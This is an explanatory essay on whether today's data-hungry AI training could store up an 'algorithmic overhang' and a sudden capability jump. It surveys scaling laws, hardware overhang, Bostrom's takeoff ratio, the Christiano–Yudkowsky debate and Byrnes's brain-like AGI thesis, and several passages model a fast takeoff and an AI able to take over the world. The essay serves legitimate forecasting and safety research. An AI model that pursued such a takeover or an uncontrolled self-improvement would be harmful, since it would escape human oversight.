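# Algorithmic overhang: could today's inefficient AI training lead to a sudden jump in capability?

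## What is an algorithmic overhang?

Today's AI systems learn from far more data and computation than a person needs. This may point to an algorithmic overhang, meaning large efficiency gains that are possible on existing chips but that nobody has yet found or used. If researchers, or AI systems doing research, found a much better way of learning, they could apply it at once to the huge number of chips that companies had installed for the old one, and capability might rise suddenly. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made an early version of this argument in 2010. Other researchers expect efficiency gains to continue gradually and visibly, and to depend on growth in computing power.

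### Training, inference and compute

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, cut into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). The model predicts each next token, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In a later stage, post-training, developers train the model further on worked examples and on tasks that a person or a program can grade. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference.

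Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers often don't disclose this figure, so the chart in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates the figures that developers reported from those that the research group Epoch AI estimated, for instance from the type of chip and the length of the training run.

More compute pays for more parameters and for more tokens to train them on. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to this relation in the study that introduced their Chinchilla model:

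L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from many training runs. Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so more compute allows a larger N and D, which shrinks both fractions, though each doubling of compute shrinks them by less than the one before.

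As loss has fallen, performance on tests has improved. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, training with more compute, power and data "has consistently led to better performance". In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain plotted models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing, but above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute.

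Developers can also improve models in ways other than increasing training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a counterpart that had extra training in reasoning and could think for longer before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1-high scored 77% with a small amount of additional compute. Developers have since commonly begun spending more compute at inference, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

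### What a child hears and what a model reads

Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given amount of data or experience. The usual example compares how much language a child is exposed to with how much text a model is trained on.

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) put rough bounds on how many words people hear and read. A child surrounded by talk hears up to about a million words a month, or 200 million by the age of 20. Ten to fifteen years of steady reading, at two or three books a week for much of that time, could bring the total to 400 million. A child who grows up with little talk hears perhaps 100,000 words a month, or some 30 million by 20, and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. By comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained the larger of its two 2026 models on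 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4* technical report, 2026).

| Learner | Language input | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Person aged 20, little talk, no reading | 30 million words | Frank |
| Person aged 20, much talk, heavy reading | 400 million words | Frank |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion tokens | Frank |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion tokens | Frank |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens | *DeepSeek-V4* |

By these figures, DeepSeek's model was trained on 80,000 to a million times as much language as a 20-year-old has heard and read. A token is a little smaller than a word, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. In 2023 Frank estimated the gap at 1,000 to 100,000 times, so the growth of training sets has widened it. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, a child would have to hear 200 million words a day until the age of 13 to match a training set of a trillion words. DeepSeek's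 corpus is about thirty times that size.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026) arrives at a similar gap in a different way. At 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while Patel puts the training sets of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel adds that models still need a lot of data after pre-training. Teaching them each new professional skill takes example answers and grading rubrics from at least hundreds of human experts, whereas an educated adult can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

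The comparison may be unfair to models, because a child also learns by seeing, touching and moving. Patel allows for this and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still far fewer than a leading model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that the non-text part of a 12-year-old's experience plausibly matches or exceeds a leading model's whole training set. The two estimates are far apart because there is no agreed rate for converting eyesight into tokens. Patel's stronger argument is that people born blind or deaf miss most of this sensory data and still reach the same general intelligence, so it is hard to believe that the volume of sensory data closes the gap.

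A more serious difficulty is that the child comparison measures data, while an algorithmic overhang is a matter of compute, and using less data doesn't always save compute. In the LessWrong essay's example, a developer who trains on the same text four times gets nearly as low a loss as one who trains once on four times as much text. The first developer uses a quarter of the data but the same amount of compute. According to the essay, most of the ways to close the gap with people would need more compute than today's methods, which would make the child a poor guide to what existing chips could do. The word counts establish that some learner manages with very little language, but not that a machine could do so with little compute.

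### Software progress and effective compute

Researchers measure improvements in method by how much they reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Software progress is this reduction over time, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. Many people call it algorithmic progress.

Suppose a lab needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model to a certain test score, and a new method reaches the same score with 10^25 FLOP. The new method's compute-equivalent gain, the number of times more compute the old method needs to match it, is 3. The lab can use the new method to reach the same score with a third of the compute, or it can use the full 3 × 10^25 FLOP and get a model that would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method. The larger model's effective compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. The new method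 triples the lab's effective compute without any new chips.

Companies sometimes publish numbers of this kind. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, says its Kimi K3 model has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of its previous generation, according to Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. Moonshot attributes the improvement to the model's architecture, training methods and "data recipes" together. This mixture is typical, and a post in Gradient Updates, an Epoch AI newsletter, calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data.

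The same post explains why a compute-equivalent gain can mislead. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain, but developers must train the large model first, and distillation does not take them beyond its capabilities. Such a gain could give many more people access to a powerful model without producing a more powerful one. Only a gain that also works at the frontier would cause the sudden rise in capability that worries people.

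The other reason is that a gain may be scale-dependent, meaning that its size changes with the amount of training compute. A method that is three times as efficient in a small experiment may give a much larger or smaller gain in a run that uses a million times as much compute.

### The meanings of "overhang"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "hardware overhang" in the book *Superintelligence* when discussing takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The term has since spread, and Zach Stein-Perlman reports in *Taboo "compute overhang"* that researchers define it in several ways. Friends who were asked what "hardware overhang" means also gave different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considers this definition useless. A reply under the post explains that arbitrarily good methods could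 train human-level AI on very little hardware, so a claim that enough hardware exists is uninformative unless it specifies how good the methods are.

Three of the meanings in circulation need separate names.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which enough chips to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time someone develops the software. As soon as one such system exists, there are probably a great many. If someone instead develops the software while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems stay rare.

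If "overhang" must have a standard meaning, Stein-Perlman would choose *room to scale up training*, meaning that an overhang exists "to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". This depends more on what a single lab could spend if it wanted to than on the world's total supply of chips. For example, a pause that held training runs down while chip factories kept producing would create such room.

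A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post described *algorithmic overhang* as the possibility that people are one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs to date have used. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of skilled people. The LessWrong wiki has a similar entry for "computing overhang", a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before.

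From here on, "overhang" alone means algorithmic overhang. The other two kinds still matter because they affect how much difference an algorithmic insight would make when it is found. Suppose a lab whose largest run used 10^26 FLOP discovers a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Its effective compute rises tenfold. If the lab could also quickly put ten times as many chips on the next run, its effective compute would rise a hundredfold, and half of that jump, in orders of magnitude, would come from the room to scale up. Hardware overhang then determines how many copies of the resulting model can run.

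The same commenter concedes that this definition has a weakness. Even someone who knew everything about every possible AGI design would still have to guess how long researchers will take to find the good ones. A far better algorithm that nobody will discover for fifty years has no bearing on what happens next year. Almost nobody doubts that better methods are possible, but that isn't enough to establish an overhang. People disagree about how close those methods are and whether researchers would find them all at once or bit by bit.

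The commenters also suggested splitting overhang by when it matters. A pre-AGI overhang exists if people could reach AGI before scaling training to the largest attainable size. Current methods might be enough with obvious adjustments and less than a Manhattan Project's worth of scaling, or researchers might have a realistic chance of finding a significant insight that gets them there. A post-AGI overhang is the gap in intelligence between the first AGI, which will probably use far-from-optimal algorithms, and a better design trained with the same compute. Research with AI's help might close this gap quickly. The distinction matters for warning time. In the pre-AGI case, human researchers would make the jump from familiar systems, whereas in the post-AGI case, very capable AI would already be at work and any jump would come from a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI improves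 AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays fixed.

### Jumps in capability and jumps in effects

A discontinuity is a single step that the earlier trend would have taken many years to make. Whether an efficiency gain is a discontinuity therefore depends on both its size and the earlier rate of progress. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, a new method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would deliver one year's progress at once, which is startling but not a discontinuity. If it had been growing threefold a year, the same method would deliver about two years' progress, and a thousandfold gain would deliver a little over six.

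A jump in what AI systems can do is also different from a jump in their effects on the world, mainly because of hardware overhang. A model might be only slightly better than its predecessor, exactly on trend, yet be the first that can do some job without supervision. If companies already own enough chips to run a million copies, the labour market for that job could change within months. Conversely, a new method might produce a model far more capable than any before it, but if the model needs so much hardware that only a handful of copies can run, little would change outside the lab for a while.

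Running models more efficiently directly increases the effects AI can have. When the preceding text is a million tokens long, DeepSeek's larger 2026 model needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor needed, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. At that length, the same chips can in principle produce nearly four times as much output, regardless of what it took to train the model. Capability and effects are not fully separate, though, because models now get better answers by thinking for longer. A company with spare chips can run more copies or let each copy think more, and the second choice also raises capability.

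## How could inefficient learning store up a sudden jump?

The supply of chips can build up while researchers look for a more efficient method, but the inefficient method stores nothing by itself. People developed this argument before large language models existed, when AI barely worked.

### Chips that arrive before the software

For decades, prominent computer scientists used the falling price of hardware to predict when AI would arrive. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) summarised their reasoning. ("Singularity" was then a common word for an explosive takeoff.) These scientists expected processing power beyond that of a human brain to become cheap within several decades, and somebody to write software with human-level abilities within two decades after that. Human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

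The second step is the weakest, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program a mind. In a blog post about the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg points out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspects that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must run one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't achieve more than a thousand people working for ten.

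Shulman and Sandberg then asked how much hardware would exist when the software first worked, which depends on what had been limiting AI progress.

If hardware is the limit, researchers build the first human-level system as soon as the largest computer they can afford is able to run it. That system uses nearly all their computing power, leaving little for more copies, so growth from then on can be no faster than growth in hardware.

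If software is what limits progress, hardware keeps improving through years of failed attempts and passes the level that a human-level system would need. When someone finds the missing ideas, developers can immediately run many copies of the system, or faster or bigger versions, so the takeoff comes late and is very sharp.

So an optimist about software should expect an early takeoff that starts out no faster than hardware growth, while a pessimist should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. Sandberg worries more about a sudden takeoff, because after years of disappointing results most societies would be unprepared and there would be little time to make the new systems safe. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* has since made a similar argument for building AGI soon,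 on the grounds that the overhang is plausibly lower now than it will be later.

Sandberg's conclusion depends on the software arriving nearly complete. If it arrives in parts, each making AI somewhat more useful, developers use each period's chips as they go, and even a late takeoff can be smooth. A large stock of chips may also be hard to use at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the tools for dividing and coordinating research limit how much of it anyone can usefully do at one time.

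In 2010, most chips were used for things unrelated to AI. Today, companies buy chips by the hundred thousand because they already have a method that improves with more computation, and the more computation it needs, the more chips they install. Inefficient training therefore adds to the stock of chips that a better method could use. But these chips already run capable AI, which the new method would replace, whereas Shulman and Sandberg had imagined a first AI arriving on machines that ran nothing comparable.

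### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more general way to think about speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to one of its chapters for an online reading group, states the relation as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter by adding effort. If optimization power doubles while recalcitrance falls to a fifth of what it was, improvement becomes ten times as fast.

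Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low once AI reaches human level. Researchers might find one last key insight when everything else is ready. A project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. A system that had learned to read might quickly absorb everything people have written. Effort would probably rise too, first because success attracts money and later because the AI itself would do much of the work. Bostrom thinks a takeoff lasting minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades, though a slow takeoff is still possible.

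In these terms, an algorithmic overhang is a stretch of low recalcitrance that nobody has reached yet. The equation is true by definition, so we can't use it to find out whether such a stretch exists. A commenter on the guide objects that developers would have used the easy sources of improvement long before human level. For example, they would be unlikely to have a human-level system that could read very fast but hadn't yet read most of the internet. The objection has held up well on this point, since developers were training models on trillions of words years before those models could do most skilled work.

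Another commenter suggests that the right algorithm might be so different from its predecessors that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does. In that case, nobody could have taken advantage of the hardware earlier. But the commenter admits that this leaves unexplained why the algorithm would start working so abruptly.

### One million chips

A large gain can still come slowly. Suppose the world has one million AI chips, and the first system able to do a skilled person's job needs 500,000 of them to work at a person's pace. Then two copies can run at once. If the number of chips doubles every year, it will take about 19 years to have enough for a million copies.

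Now suppose the first such system needs only one chip. A million copies can then run on the same hardware on the first day.

In a third case, the first system needs 500,000 chips, the stock stays at a million chips, and researchers halve the requirement once a year. After 19 years a copy needs one chip, so a million copies can run. Software has become about 500,000 times as efficient, the same as the difference between the first two cases, but the number of copies never more than doubled in a year. So even if we knew how far today's methods are from the best possible ones, we couldn't infer from that how fast anyone will close the gap.

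Besides running more copies, as in the example, developers could use a sudden gain to train a more capable model. With a new training method whose compute-equivalent gain is 10, a run on 100,000 chips could match one that used all one million chips with the old method. This is the most direct route to higher capability, though the developers still have to wait for the run to finish.

They could also run more copies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines the argument that whoever has enough chips to find a good AI design will also have enough to run a great many copies, because the search probably takes far more computation than training one system, which in turn takes far more than running it. But a gain in training efficiency doesn't carry over in full to running. Suppose a new method cuts training compute tenfold, and the saving divides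 evenly between the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Each then shrinks by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2. A model with a third of the parameters takes roughly a third of the computation to run, so the same chips can run about three times as many copies, not ten.

The last use for the hardware is to run each copy faster. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, argued that biological minds run at a fixed rate while software can move to faster hardware. If software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run it far above human speed by the time it exists. If 100 chips could run one copy 100 times as fast, the hypothetical stock of chips would run 10,000 such copies, each doing a century of thinking in a year.

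In research, thinking speed may matter more than the number of researchers, because a faster thinker can speed up a chain of steps that a larger team can't divide up. The writer Kevin Kelly has objected that faster thinkers would soon be waiting on slower processes. In AI research, one such process is the training run, which takes the same time however fast the researcher thinks.

Developers could also set the copies to work on AI research. Shulman described the role of the chip stock in a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of arguments between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post concerns software emulations of human brains:

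ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the research effort spent so far on improving the software, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as s grows. With h fixed, software progress may be steady. According to Shulman, if a project then obtains ten times the hardware, its software improvement explodes immediately. In this model a stock of chips matters even if no single discovery is dramatic, because the project can use the chips to make discoveries.

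### Why gains might never pile up

The best-known defenders of gradual progress still expect AI to change the world quickly. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but spread across the world rather than concentrated in one system. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would still be far faster than any economic growth on record. Both think the steps before powerful AI will be large enough to notice and close enough together to follow.

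Christiano argues in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already enormously valuable. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half that sum, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of extraordinary profits. The argument appears at length in a later exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

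AI Impacts adds a made-up example about guns. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets go faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who can only reach 100 metres per second will then spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to reach 500. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but the buyer's value for money doesn't, since the better gun costs so much more. AI Impacts presents this as theory and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

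The same reasoning applies to chips. With a million chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, a method that did the same work on half of them would free $15 billion worth of hardware. The more chips a company has, the more it gains from finding such a method, and the harder it should look. Once it has the method, it has a strong reason to use it in the next training run. On this view, companies use efficiency gains about as fast as they find them, so unused gains don't build up.

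Hanson gives another reason to expect small gains. Studies of innovation generally find that most of its value lies in many small improvements, and Hanson argues that most tools need a few key insights plus thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. Hanson's example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart meant the team to use its tools to build better tools, but it didn't become radically more productive, even with the right key ideas.

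Hanson also suggested that if a few big ideas dominated progress in AI, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. But the distribution of citations looks much the same in almost every field, and Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit the pattern. This is weak evidence, because citations might depend only on how a paper ranks within its field. The distribution would then look the same however large the biggest advances were. Hanson recognised this possibility but thought it unlikely.

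Yudkowsky's main reply is that a slightly worse predecessor may exist and still be useless. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor an hour earlier that almost could. A tiny design change can move the multiplication factor from 0.999, where the reaction dies out, to 1.001, where it grows. Yudkowsky thinks the small biological difference between chimpanzees and people had a similarly large effect. Christiano answers that AI developers select for usefulness and evolution didn't, so developers will find useful intermediate designs that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky still thinks it matters that a small change to a brain made so much more possible.

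The reactor analogy also shows a gap in the argument from profit. A system built before a key insight can't benefit from it, however much money its developer raises, and one built after it already has the advantage. Investors can fund more of a search that is making progress, but they can't easily fund an idea nobody has had. The gradual view is therefore strongest for improvements researchers can reach by spending more on known lines of work, and weaker for a method unlike anything they are working on. According to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

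AI Impacts considers a related argument, that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm that someone could discover in a single step. It responds that people have invented many simple things, but large discontinuities have been rare. It would change its mind if there were both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities.

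### What a jump requires

An algorithmic overhang produces a sudden rise in capability only if four things are true.

1. **A far better method exists.** If today's methods are within a factor of two or three of the best possible, there is little to store up, however many chips companies install.
2. **Researchers find it abruptly.** A 500,000-fold gain spread over 19 annual doublings is fast progress but not a jump. The gain has to come from a single discovery or from many discoveries in quick succession. Automated research might cause the second, through the kind of software intelligence explosion that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes.
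3. **It works on the chips and at the scale available.** The installed chips suit the operations that today's models use. A method that needed a different kind of chip would have to wait for factories to make it. Its gain might also be scale-dependent and shrink in a run that used a million chips.
4. **Someone can redirect enough compute quickly.** If twenty companies each own 50,000 of the million chips, the company that finds the method has a twentieth of the stock at first, and most of that may be busy serving customers. The other companies' chips matter only once they have the method too.

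Each of these can be partly true. A thousandfold gain found over three years would be much less sudden than the same gain found in a month. A developer that could at first move only a tenth of its chips to the new method would start with a tenth of the computation and get more as contracts ended.

Copying software isn't one of the causes of a sudden jump. AI Impacts notes that almost every product costs more to develop than to reproduce, and that this rarely causes a discontinuity because the new product usually replaces many copies of something slightly worse. A better audio player can spread to millions of computers, but those computers already had audio players. Copying multiplies the effect of a jump that has already happened for some other reason.

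The inefficiency of today's learning is relevant only to whether a far better method exists, and it doesn't settle that question. The comparison with a child is about how much data learning takes, not how much computation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the human brain is evidence of a method that also needs little computation.

Even if Byrnes is right, we can't infer from inefficiency whether researchers will find the method in a month or over twenty years, whether it will run on Nvidia's current chips, or how many of those chips its discoverer will control. Petrol engines, for example, have wasted most of the energy in their fuel for more than a century, and engineers have improved them gradually.

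## Does the human brain show that a far more efficient learner is waiting to be found?

The human brain is a very efficient learner. A person learns language from millions of words, while today's models need trillions, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, makes the fullest recent case that AI researchers will sooner or later build something comparable, and that it will arrive suddenly. Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, researches brain-like AI at the Astera Institute. Byrnes thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never become superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to get there.

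### One design for every skill

The argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards the whole cortex as running more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning.

Many neuroscientists would dispute that, so Byrnes falls back on the argument that the brain's design, whatever it is, has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes at two bits each, and that covers the entire body. Evolution also had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, and can take up new fields such as industrial design without any change to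 it.

Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack, and that developers make up for its absence with more compute and engineering. By AGI, Byrnes means an AI that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Some people can do this, so some algorithm can. Byrnes believes language models never will, but doesn't argue for this in the essay.

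### One gaming GPU

Byrnes guesses that AI with human-level ability and speed would need about one consumer gaming GPU, both to run and to train from scratch. Byrnes also estimates that training it would take a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a thousandfold reduction would bring that to roughly 2 × 10^22.

The guess about a gaming GPU is bolder. A high-end one does around 10^14 operations a second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year, so finishing training within a year would mean using over 6,000 times less compute than GPT-4's training did. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks.

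These numbers rest on what Byrnes calls "lots of opinions" about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend them in the essay. A commenter uses a larger rough estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a brain's lifetime computation, an amount of compute that cost about $200,000 at the time. GPT-4 still used about 70 times as much, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses over 300 times as much. So Byrnes could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and today's training would still look wasteful. But the waste in compute would then be a few hundredfold, far less than the 80,000-fold or greater gap in words.

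### Why the last stretch might be short

Byrnes's most unusual claim is an estimate that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the new method's first impressive result to superintelligence. Byrnes says the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models.

The difference comes from imitation. Language models get most of their ability by imitating text that people wrote, which makes them useful early but, Byrnes thinks, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, because getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond takes little more. Children can also build knowledge that nobody gave them.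 In Nicaragua, deaf children who had grown up without a grammatical language created a new sign language.

On this view, a system that lacks a piece it needs for superintelligence would also be unable to do anything impressive, so a system that does impress people would have few pieces missing. Developers could then make easy improvements, such as adding neurons, using faster chips and having copies pool what they have learned.

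Byrnes thinks the transition would take two years at most, and doesn't rule out a single training run completing it within a week. In Bostrom's ratio, recalcitrance would be low throughout, so the takeoff would be sharp even if no AI helped with the research. Byrnes disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who has stressed AI improving AI. Byrnes thinks the critical part will be over by the time AI is good enough at AI research to do that. Until shortly before then, the new systems would be obscure and less useful than language models, and companies might never deploy them. Byrnes says this is probably 5 to 25 years away, "but who knows".

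### If it exists, why has nobody found it?

Christiano's argument from profit applies here, because a method worth trillions should already have attracted enough effort to uncover it. Byrnes concedes that when a lot of money is at stake, people rarely make sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier. The exceptions in the essay are the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Bats and suitcases are weak comparisons for AI, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving them.

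The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, was a better example. It remained unproven despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame. Byrnes wrote that billions of dollars might have produced a proof, but not necessarily. The difficulty also didn't mean that the proof was complicated, because many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

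On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept it.

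Part of Byrnes's analogy still holds. The proof took 167 years, so many clever people can want a result for a very long time without finding it.

The proof looks much less like a simple idea that everyone had overlooked. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). If so, nobody could have found this proof in 1950. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to some 60,000 pages in prose. Alpöge bets that most of the material is unnecessary, so a short proof may yet emerge and support Byrnes's point.

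The way the proof arrived doesn't fully fit either side's view. Progress was visible for months. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of Riemann's function lie on one line, but had raised the share proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, AI had also shown that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line, compared with a trivial limit of 1/2. Yet a week before the proof came, forecasters still expected it around 2035, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. So there were intermediate steps, as Christiano would expect, but they gave most people little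 warning.

### Could language models get there first, or find the method themselves?

Another objection to Byrnes is that language models might reach superintelligence before any rival method matters. Byrnes doesn't believe this, but he accepts that he could be wrong and says "we'll find out one way or the other quite soon".

By early 2026 Byrnes had softened the wording. In an interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes dropped the word "plateau", because chess engines haven't plateaued either and still can't do most things. Byrnes now claims that on some dimensions language models will never match a human brain. Asked about AI agents that work for hours on software, Byrnes supposed their abilities were a surprise, but had never had a strong opinion on how far they would get. Byrnes still expects a new paradigm, and said that language models struggle more the further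 a task lies from anything people have written down.

Language models might instead discover the new method, which would make it part of a continuous process of AI doing AI research. Byrnes answered in the essay that language models will be helpful tools in the way that Google and PyTorch (a programming library for building neural networks) are. He added that it hardly matters who makes the discovery, since the dangerous period comes afterwards.

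The first answer looks much weaker now. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which no programming library does. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician steered the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. That seems right about this proof, but many other results needed much less steering. Torres notes that Quanta contrasted Alpöge's long collaboration with OpenAI's release in October of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also very far from anything people had written down.

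Mathematics may still be a special case, because a program can check a proof, whereas judging a new learning method usually means training models with it. In the comment Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky thinks the methods should carry over to anything "you can definitely test", and he counts better AI among those things.

Byrnes's own estimate makes this problem worse for his argument. If the new method needs only one gaming GPU, an AI researcher can test a candidate for next to nothing and could test thousands at once. Byrnes's best answer is that a brain-like method shows no promise until nearly every piece is in place, so a search would have no partial successes to guide it. In any case, who makes the discovery matters because it affects how much warning the world gets.

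### Must something slow it down?

The last objection, which resembles the one made to Bostrom, is that developers would use scale, speed and copying early to compensate for whatever the system still lacked. Byrnes replies that some bottleneck would then have to slow progress, letting the method do impressive things but keeping it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of one. Researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would suddenly make sense once somebody understood the outline. In July 2026 Byrnes added that the long run of efficiency gains in language models comes from their reliance on data and compute, and so wouldn't apply to this method.

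Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments under Byrnes's essay that before anyone has the complete method, someone will have a worse version of it. That version might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain does to match top experts, but developers would run it anyway on the huge clusters they had built for language models. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers would need time to get from the inefficient version to the efficient one.

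A learner with a simple core can still be slow to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but they took years of research to reach their present level. Greenblatt also thinks the brain looks more complicated than a language model.

Greenblatt also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. On a bell curve of Go players, a skilled player is perhaps 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved AlphaZero by 2 to 4 standard deviations, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI near the level of top human experts, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. A project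 that began on a gaming GPU could scale up that much, since the world has millions of AI chips, but one that already filled a large data centre could not.

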